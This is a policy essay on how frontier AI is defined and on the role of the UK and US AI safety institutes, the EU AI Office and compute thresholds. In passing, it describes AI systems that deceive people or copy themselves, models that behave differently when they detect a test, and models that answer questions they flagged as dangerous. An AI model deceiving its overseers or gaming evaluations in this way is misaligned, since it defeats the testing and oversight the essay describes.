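# Who Decides Which AI Models Count as Frontier, and the Role of AI Safety Institutes

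## The definition agreed at Bletchley and the decision it left open

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Governments began to single these models out in 2023. Developers could not reliably predict what each new generation would be able to do, and some abilities that seemed likely to emerge, such as finding security holes in software or helping to design a pathogen, could cause great harm. Several laws and international agreements now place extra duties on the developers of frontier models, so someone has to decide which models count.

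The best-known international definition of frontier AI comes from the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a short statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined a year later. The declaration is a political statement and is not legally binding.

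The Bletchley Declaration states that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI. It defines the frontier as "highly capable general-purpose AI models, including foundation models", that could do many kinds of task, as well as "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The models must also "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

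### General-purpose models, and some narrow ones

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a letter, debugging a program and explaining a tax form, while a narrow model does only one, such as playing Go. Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are models that developers train on broad data at large scale and then adapt to many uses.

The UK government, which hosted the summit, supplied most of the wording. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction that UK officials issued before the event, had already defined frontier AI as general-purpose models on a par with the best in existence. It described models that "can" perform a wide variety of tasks, which the Declaration changed to "could". The change may only be a matter of drafting, but "could" also covers a model whose range nobody has yet demonstrated, which would matter to anyone trying to classify a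 model before its release.

People interpreted even the seemingly easy part of the definition differently, and nobody had the authority to settle who was right. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper from the week before the summit, counted the language models underlying ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as frontier AI. It excluded the image generator DALL·E 3, along with AlphaGo and AlphaFold, because they cannot do as many kinds of task. A week after the summit, the think tank Centre for Future Generations published *The Bletchley Declaration and the safety of frontier AI*, which named DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, another image generator, as frontier AI alongside ChatGPT and Claude.

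The definition includes a clause on narrow AI because the British organisers did not think they could know in advance how general the riskiest systems would be. Their example of narrow AI that could be risky was a model for bioengineering. They left low-risk narrow systems and what they called "sub-frontier foundation models" out of the summit's planned scope.

The definition therefore has two tests. A narrow system qualifies if it could cause harm, while a general-purpose model, on the most natural reading, qualifies by its rank among other models, whether or not it is dangerous. A general-purpose model somewhat behind the leaders but unusually capable in virology would meet neither test. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper that had helped to spread the term a few months earlier, avoids this gap by reserving the term for highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous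 enough to threaten public safety. It also warns that any binding rule would need "a much more precise definition" than its own.

### Which day is "today"?

If "today" means November 2023, the threshold would be fixed at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest model then on the market. GPT-4 led the capability index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, for about a year from March 2023. Many models have since passed that level.

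*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of at least 30 models by June 2025 with training compute above 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), about the scale of GPT-4.

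Counting models by training compute misses some that match GPT-4, because developers have learned to get more capability out of each operation. Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card priced under $2,500 can run models that match the world's best from 6 to 12 months before. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on particular benchmarks. But GPT-4 is now more than three years old, so on the fixed reading, "frontier" includes models that a hobbyist can run at home.

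Many of those are *open-weight* models, meaning the developer has published the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, for anyone to download. The best open-weight models are far more capable than GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Regulators would also have trouble finding everyone covered by a rule that applied to all of these models, since a developer cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

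If "today" instead means the current date, the class shrinks to very few models. The Decoder reported that the lead on Epoch AI's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first among 198 models with a score of 161, according to ProPakistani, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 160. Whether the frontier had one member that month or two depends on whether 160 is close enough to "match" 161. By September both models had successors, and Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first and GPT-6 Astra second on a different index, from Artificial Analysis (2026). An official who needed two months to test a model could easily finish after it had dropped out of the class.

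Hardly anyone who works with the term reads it that strictly. Sexton's own list, from May 2026, has seven frontier models from seven developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a model as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the best. These are sensible choices, but the sentence from Bletchley doesn't support any of them over the others.

The governments also left open how to compare a model with the leaders. A model may equal them at mathematics and lag well behind at hacking, and the governments did not settle whether it has to match them in everything, in something or on average. They also did not settle whether unreleased models count among "today's most advanced". Sexton noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting access to their latest models because of how good these were at cyber offence and defence. If models that outsiders cannot access count, outsiders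 cannot apply the test.

The British government's scientific advisers seem to have understood the definition in yet another way. In *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), which is not a statement of policy, they wrote that for future systems to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI" they would need better memory, planning and accuracy than current models had, more autonomy, and some ability to improve themselves after release. Read literally, this means that no model of October 2023 fully qualified. The best existing models would always meet a standard of parity with the best existing models, so the advisers apparently had an absolute standard of generality in mind.

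The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, dropped the word "today's". Sixteen companies signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which compares models with "the most advanced models". This leans towards the reading in which the frontier moves as models improve. But if only one or two models qualify at a time, most of the signatories had promised nothing, which is unlikely to have been the intention. The matter is still unsettled. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses a boundary without fixed thresholds that shifts even with a model's tools and permissions, so a model might cross it without further training. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several competing definitions, one of which is that "frontier AI" is hype.

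### What the governments undertook to do

The governments at Bletchley agreed a loose definition and gave nobody the job of interpreting it, which makes the looseness more damaging. The Declaration contains no list of frontier models, no test for drawing one up and no procedure for settling disputes. The governments' agenda had two parts. The first was to identify risks of shared concern and build a scientific understanding of them. The second was to build "respective risk-based policies across our countries", including more transparency from developers, suitable metrics for evaluation, tools for safety testing and more expertise inside government. They also promised to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

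The Bletchley Declaration does not specify who decides which models count as frontier. Its closest remark is that countries could, where appropriate, make "classifications and categorisations of risk based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". To the extent that the signatories considered classification, they left it to each country. The British hosts had seen the need to identify the frontier, and their introduction to the summit described work under way to establish where it "currently is and where it may advance to in the future". But this was a national research project, and its findings would not have bound other countries.

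On the second day, a smaller group met without China. It consisted of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the resulting statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their countries, and Britain announced its AI Safety Institute to build the skills for such tests. The participants spoke of testing "the next generation" of models but did not work out who would decide which models belonged to it.

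Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, welcomed the Declaration the day it was issued. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), he also identified what was missing, and asked governments to agree at the next summit on which standards had to be international and which each country could set for itself. At that summit, in Seoul, they again postponed the substantive decisions. According to the UK government, countries there aimed to develop proposals on severe risks before the following summit, in France.

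### Five jobs inside one decision

"Deciding which models count as frontier" sounds like a single act. It is really five jobs, and different people can do them.

Someone has to set the criterion for which models count as frontier. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023) explain in *Defining "Frontier AI"* that in the United States, Congress usually defines a key term in legislation, and an agency then writes regulations precise enough for companies to know whether they fall under it. The governments at Bletchley did something like the first step when they agreed on a definition.

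Somebody has to produce evidence about each model. Training compute is the easier kind to produce because it is a single number that a developer can estimate before training starts. Capability evaluations are closer to what people worry about because they test what a model can do, for instance whether it can break into a practice computer network or correct errors in a laboratory procedure. But evaluators mostly have to wait until the model exists, and the results depend on how well they designed the test. In 2023 the British advisers found no universally agreed metrics for dangerous characteristics, and Ó hÉigeartaigh called the whole field "nascent".

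The next step is to apply the criterion to a named model. A developer may do this for its own product, which is *self-classification*, or a body with legal authority may rule that a particular model belongs in the regulated class, which is *designation*. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that nobody can enforce or comply with a rule about a category of product without some way to tell whether a given product is in the category.

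Developers will sometimes object to an agency's definition of "frontier model", and a judge could end up choosing the boundary. The same paper describes a similar dispute over electric motors. In 2010 the US Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. The manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it deferred to the department. The Supreme Court has since ended that kind of deference. Unless Congress has given the agency the power to define the term, a judge would now compare the two sides' definitions and pick the one more faithful to the statute.

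The last task is updating the definition as models improve, and a California bill shows how this can be left undone even when the other tasks look finished. The version of SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and also models likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute "in 2024". The bill fixed the comparison date, which the governments at Bletchley had left open. But someone would still have had to work out each year how little compute was needed to match 2024's performance. *Legal Considerations* warns that if a federal law copied the wording without expressly giving an agency that task, companies could challenge every updated figure in court. California's legislators later dropped the clause, and the governor vetoed the bill.

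### What follows from the label

The definition matters because the "frontier" label brings duties, most commonly reporting. Sexton's summary of the laws in Europe, California and New York lists incident reports, published risk assessments and, for the EU's top class of models, cybersecurity requirements. Testing is another duty, and at Bletchley the companies in the smaller group agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes adding regular outside audits for the frontier class.

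The most serious consequence is delay. Some participants at Bletchley suggested that governments should presume a model dangerous, perhaps once it reaches a certain level of capability, and require it to pass "gates" before release until its developer proves it safe. The companies that signed in Seoul voluntarily adopted part of this approach by promising not to deploy a frontier model if they could not bring its risks below thresholds that they would set in advance.

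A frontier threshold can cause problems if it is too low, too high or too vague. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a threshold set at today's frontier will soon catch smaller firms that may lack the means to comply. The Center for Data Innovation points out that a threshold set too high leaves risky systems outside the rules meant to cover them. A vague threshold leads cautious companies to do more than the law requires and others to break it unintentionally.

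Developers also have reasons both to want the frontier label and to avoid it. The British advisers observed in 2023 that a reputation for powerful models helps a company attract investment. The same company may readily call its model the most advanced at launch but be much less willing to repeat that claim to a regulator.

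## What AI Safety Institutes were set up to do

AI Safety Institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. The governments at the summit defined frontier AI but did not name anyone to apply the definition. Under their founding documents, the two institutes were to produce evidence about models but had no power to rule on them, including on whether a model was frontier.

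### The British institute

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the prime minister and the technology secretary announced in April 2023. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, presented the institute's founding document to Parliament, the UK government's policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The institute was part of her department, and Parliament passed no law to create it, so it had no legal power to demand a model or a document from a company.

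The government gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". It was to evaluate advanced models, do research on safety, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. The government wanted its own testers mostly because developers tested their models to no common standard, nobody outside could verify the results, and tests that touched on national security needed secret knowledge that only governments had. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Donelan (2023) added that national security tests could have legal consequences for private testers.

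The government said the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". The institute would not designate any system as "safe" or be responsible for decisions to release one, and its evaluations were not pass/fail tests.

These disclaimers don't quite settle who decides which models count as frontier, because a body that never calls a model safe could still rule that it is frontier. The paper's glossary comes closer to an answer. In it, the government called the terms "advanced AI" and "frontier AI" contested, used both loosely for the cutting edge, and said it intended to define its terms more clearly before responding to the consultation on its AI white paper. Ministers and their officials were responsible for setting the criterion, and the institute's research would inform them.

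The institute adopted the summit's scope, and its staff had to decide what fell within it to plan their work. This is the best evidence that the institute had a role in deciding which models count as frontier, but its decisions about its own workload put no duty on developers.

The government put an initial £100 million into the Taskforce and committed to funding the institute at its 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. The institute also got priority access to public supercomputers, including the new Isambard-AI machine in Bristol. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff.

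### The American institute

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the US Commerce Department several tasks on AI. According to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024), the government created the US AI Safety Institute the following month to support that work. The department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. Neither the institute nor its British counterpart had a statutory basis.

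The claim is more plausible in the American case, because Biden's order did create a power to classify models, but it gave that power to the Secretary of Commerce. The order told the secretary to define which models companies would have to report to the government, and set a provisional threshold of 10^26 FLOP until then. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 through its export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the institute had no power to decide which models the rule would cover. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

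Gina Raimondo, Commerce Secretary under Biden, set out the U.S. AI Safety Institute's aims in May 2024. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists the problems the institute was to work on, including "a lack of standardized metrics for frontier AI" and underdeveloped testing methods. Anyone deciding which models count as frontier needs such metrics, so in that sense the institute was to prepare for the decision. Its three goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and support coordination, and they did not include making the decision itself.

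The American body has far less money than the British one. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts this at about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million.

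In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the American body in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said that was too little for the work the body would have to do. He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, along with another that would have lifted a cap on how many technical experts the body could hire. Without a statute, the body depends on the executive branch, and a new administration can change its name, priorities and managers without asking Congress.

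### What the developers agreed to

Neither institute could compel a company to do anything, so both needed developers to give them access to their systems. Earlier in 2023, leading companies had promised the British Taskforce priority access. In the British institute's founding paper, the government wrote that the institute's research would "depend on access to frontier AI systems", but said only that it would "seek" the same priority access for it.

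At the testing session on the second day at Bletchley, participants turned such promises into a multilateral plan. According to the UK government's record, testers would examine models before and after release for harmful capabilities, especially those that could affect national security, public safety or society. Each government would make sure that its own country's models were tested externally and, where it safely could, share the results with other countries where the developer planned to offer the model. The British institute's first milestone was to have its evaluations ready for the next generation of models, some of which companies would release in 2024.

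In a press release, the UK government called this a move away from leaving the companies solely responsible for determining whether their models were safe. That was fair as a statement of intent, but the ten companies took on no duty to hand over any particular model.

The division of labour by country also suited Britain badly, because most of the companies present were American. Under the plan, the US government would be responsible for testing most of the models the British institute wanted to examine, and Britain would have to rely on goodwill or shared results.

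The American institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST said at the time that the agreements would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, but it did not define "major". The two institutes also began working together, and NIST lists a joint test they ran before a model's release.

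In May 2026 the American body, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Experts from across the government may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

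CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some on state-of-the-art models that the developers had not released. Voluntary agreements can therefore give government testers access to a model well before the public sees it, when a classification would be most useful, but they do not guarantee access to every such model. The announcement sets no rule for which models a company must submit. It covered five developers, but not Meta or Amazon Web Services, which had both joined the testing session at Bletchley.

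### How an institute chooses what to test

An institute that tests only some models is in a sense classifying them, even if the choice has no legal effect. The British institute's founding paper gives little guidance on how to choose. The institute was to focus on the most advanced current capabilities and on future developments, and to consider both open-source and restricted-access systems.

In practice, which models an institute tests depends heavily on who controls access to them. Before release, only the developer can supply a model, so the developer first judges whether it is worth testing, and the institute chooses from the models it hears about. After release, testers can use a commercial model as any customer would, but its safeguards make dangerous abilities harder to measure. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without asking permission.

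NIST's list of CAISI publications includes assessments of several models from DeepSeek, and of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai. Both are Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. CAISI has published much less about the American models it tests under its agreements. As a result, outsiders can check its judgement mostly on models that trail the leaders, and have little information with which to check it on frontier models.

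Those assessments do compare named models with the frontier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that model about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking ability to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

NIST (2026) also published a chart of the most capable American and Chinese models over time, with open circles for "non-frontier" ones. Its scale works like chess ratings. A gap of *d* points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(*d*/400), so 400 points multiplies them by ten and 100 points by about 1.8. The chart includes 95% confidence intervals, which a regulator would need to tell whether two models really differ.

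This classification is unofficial, and it raises questions that the Bletchley definition leaves open. GLM-5.2 was further behind overall than in hacking, so someone would have to decide which of the two measures counts. DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, which puts it outside the frontier as CAISI uses the word but inside it under the one-year rule in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

Private partners also use the word "frontier" in their own way, and can apply it broadly when it carries no duties. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry test built with the American centre under a research agreement from February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale ran it on "roughly 30 frontier models", while Sexton's list from five months earlier has seven.

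DualChem also shows how an institute with little money can share the work of producing evidence. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and experts put together 600 questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale keeps the questions private because developers' models do misleadingly well on widely circulated tests. The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. They often flagged a question as potentially dangerous and then answered it anyway. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the analysis and policy decisions had to remain with the government.

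### New names and a different list of risks

What an institute looks for also affects which models stand out. In 2023 the British government gave its institute four areas to begin with:

- abilities that help people do harm, such as hacking or weapons design
- effects on society, including bias, manipulation and damage to democracy
- the strength of a system's safeguards
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer effectively constrain a system, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself

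In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change cut back the second area and left the others largely in place, including research on loss of control. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office and still has a research role, describing its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

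The American remit changed more. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Secretary of Commerce, re-established the US institute as CAISI. SSTI, an organisation that follows science and innovation policy, reported that the new centre would be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

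By October 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using Trump's preferred term for AI. Its testing remit barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists among its tasks assessing rival countries' systems, looking for hidden backdoors in them, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The centre therefore evaluates American models and also defends the companies that make them when other governments want to regulate those companies.

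The American list does not mention loss of control. The wording "such as" allows for it, but a requirement that risks be demonstrable probably makes it harder to include, since most of the evidence so far comes from artificial test settings. Such a centre might not prioritise a model that was ordinary at hacking and chemistry but unusually good at evading its operators. The narrower list is more practical for classification, though. Testers can measure whether a model breaks into a network much more easily than its effect on democracy, and an official who has to defend a decision about a named model will want a result that others can reproduce.

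### Control over the American centre's findings

If officials are going to rely on an institute's measurements, it matters who manages the institute and who can withhold its results. Both have been unsettled at the American centre. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director.

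Lutnick has since invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, and the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior staff report to them, according to a report by the news site The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

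The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had begun to ask why in August. However, the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, and by December it had also published an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in mid-August, and guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. It is also taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps a user do something harmful. The centre may have paused and then resumed publishing, but its public list does not show a return to regular reporting on unreleased American models, which a decision about the frontier would most often concern.

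### Institutes in other legal positions

The European AI Office, which the European Commission set up within its own staff in 2024, has far stronger legal backing. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, fine its developer and designate the model as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable models. A developer can decline to cooperate with the British or American testers, but it risks a penalty if it doesn't cooperate in the EU.

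South Korea's AI Safety Institute has a basis in statute but is not a regulator. It opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives it a legal basis as a research and support body, while the government sets the rules for the most powerful models. Singapore separated testing from state power further by giving the role of AI Safety Institute in 2024 to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, which can study and test models but has no authority over the companies that build them.

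The table shows which of these bodies do each of the five jobs involved in deciding which models count as frontier. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 made a security agency responsible for formally designating covered frontier models, so CAISI's own classifications remain unofficial.

| Body | Jobs it may do by law or official mandate | Jobs it does in practice |
|---|---|---|
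| UK AI Security Institute | Produce evidence, if developers cooperate | Produces evidence; applies an informal idea of the frontier when it chooses models to test |
| US CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | Produce evidence, under voluntary agreements | Produces evidence; places some named models at or behind the frontier and updates the comparison as new ones appear |
| European AI Office | All five, on the Commission's behalf: set the criterion within the limits of the AI Act, produce evidence, apply the criterion to a named model, hear the developer's objections, update the criterion | Receives developers' notifications about their models; helps to write the Commission's guidance on how to count training compute |
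| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Produce evidence and advise the government | Produces evidence through research and testing |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Produce evidence | Produces evidence, mainly through research on testing methods |

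## Writing a test that can be applied to a real model

Deciding whether a particular model is frontier requires a test that gives the same answer whoever applies it, and the wording from Bletchley doesn't provide one. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper that called for a more precise definition, has an appendix on how to write it. It recommends that the definition cover only models that there is good reason to believe could be dangerous, and that developers be able to tell before training a model whether the rules will apply to it.

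These aims conflict. Nobody has a rigorous way to predict what a planned model will be able to do, so a definition that works in advance has to rely on inputs such as data, algorithms and computing power, which are only a rough guide to danger. The appendix goes through several options and finds none fully satisfying.

Existing laws and proposals mostly draw on six criteria:

| Criterion | What someone has to measure | When the answer is available | Who can measure it |
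|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in training | Before training, as an estimate | The developer; a cloud provider can check |
| Measured capability | Scores on tests of general ability or of a dangerous skill | After training | The developer, or an outside tester with access |
| Distance from the best model | The model's scores and its rivals' scores | After training, and it changes when rivals improve | Anyone, for released models; otherwise only someone with access to several developers' models |
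| Developer's size or spending | Revenue, or the cost of training | Before training | The developer and its auditors |
| Number of users | People or businesses using the model | After release | The developer, unless the model is open-weight |
| Judged risk | How likely and how severe the harm would be | After training, and only roughly | Experts who combine test results with their own judgement |

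### Counting operations

For a language model, the usual estimate of training compute is:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*C* is the training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The computer does about two, a multiplication and an addition, to process the token, then about four more as it works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change.

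A parameter count alone can mislead, because training compute depends just as much on the amount of data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to count compute under the EU AI Act, give the example of a model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Another example model is six times as large but took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, because its developer used less than a tenth as much data.

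Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the seconds the chips ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their peak of 989 trillion operations a second, would do 3.8 × 10^25 operations in about 55 days. A cloud company that rents out the chips could make the same estimate without seeing the developer's data or code. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists this possibility among the advantages of compute as a criterion. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* explores the difficulties of verification, for both declared and undeclared training runs.

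### What the formula leaves out

The formula fits dense models, which use every parameter to process each token. Many large models are sparse and use only some of their parameters for each token. A sparse model with 1 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them per token needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens. Applying the formula to all 1 trillion parameters would give a figure 20 times as high.

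The formula also describes only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers then train the model further, and for models that reason step by step, much of this is reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Every attempt takes computing power, including those that teach the model nothing, and a count of pre-training tokens includes none of that computing power.

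This mattered little when the EU drafted its AI Act, because pre-training then made up 90–99% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind. By 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year.

Adding up all the operations would not fully fix the problem, because some raise capability much more than others. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute, though OpenAI has not published the figures needed to confirm this. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think longer before answering, which uses no training compute, but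 Epoch AI estimates that using the same extra compute for pre-training would have barely changed the score.

Distillation causes a similar problem. A developer distils a model by training it to imitate a larger "teacher". This takes much less compute than training a model to the same level from scratch. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

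Someone therefore has to decide which operations count. The European Commission tells developers to include the compute they use to generate private synthetic data (training text written by a model), even for outputs they throw away. They can leave out the compute used to train a teacher model or a reward model (which does the grading in reinforcement learning), along with the compute used for publicly accessible synthetic data, failed experiments and safety tests. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%.

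Others would count training compute differently. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article by Matteo Pistillo and colleagues, notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring it. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, because that is what researchers measured when they linked compute to performance. They also point out that many companies fine-tune the same base model (train it a little further for their own purposes), and each would have to recount the compute if fine-tuning were included. Their other reason was that fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training, but this is no longer a safe assumption because developers now do so much reasoning training.

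*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends counting more compute, including fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. It also recommends that regulators allow for compute savings of up to about tenfold when a model is trained with the help of another.

### Testing the model and comparing it with its rivals

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions built on layers of proxies easily drift from their purpose. Testing whether a model can break into a computer network removes one of those layers by measuring a capability directly.

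But a capability test requires more decisions, because someone has to choose the skill, the tasks and the pass mark. *Frontier AI Regulation* considers letting an expert regulator keep a list of dangerous capabilities and revise it as the technology changes. It warns that regulators could gradually widen the list and overburden developers. Legislators could limit this by naming the factors the regulator must weigh, such as the scale and probability of the harm, but people would argue over estimates of both too.

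A test score can be too high because the questions were in the training data, or too low because the tester gave the model too little time or poor tools. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude models much better at programming by connecting them to other software, without extra training. A model might fail a hacking test on its own but pass it with the tools an attacker would use. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. Capability tests can be used to govern a model's release, but they come too late to govern its development.

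Measuring the distance from the best model requires all of this for several models at once. The best-known test of this kind comes from the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by AI companies. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model "widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use "a range of conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments". The Forum wrote this definition to decide which companies could join, and made it wider than the current state of the art so that more of them could contribute.

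The Forum's wording settles some questions the governments left open at Bletchley. It sets a date for the comparison and leaves out models that a developer has not released or offers only to selected customers. It doesn't settle how to classify a model that does better on some benchmarks and worse on others.

The definition in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which covers models up to a year behind the best, looks almost identical to the Forum's. The paper says the main difference is that its definition also covers systems, meaning models together with the software around them. For classification, it matters more that the paper measures the gap only on a broad set of general benchmarks, while the Forum also accepts tests of dangerous skills.

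Both rules depend on the speed of progress, and *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges this weakness of time-based thresholds. If no developer improved on last year's best model, the Forum's definition would cover no new models.

### Size, users and risk

A company's revenue is easy to check, but regulators can learn almost nothing about its models from it. Legislators use it mainly to protect small firms. California, for example, reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado). A revenue test will miss a well-funded start-up that has built a dangerous model but hasn't sold much yet. The cost of training is more closely related to the model, but computing power gets cheaper, so the same sum buys a more capable model each year.

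The number of users indicates how far an error or bias could spread, and the EU includes it among the factors for designating a model. It is a poor guide to threats such as bioweapons, because one user may be enough to cause the harm. It also can't be used in a check before release, because it is only known afterward, and the developer of an open-weight model can't count the people who run their own copies.

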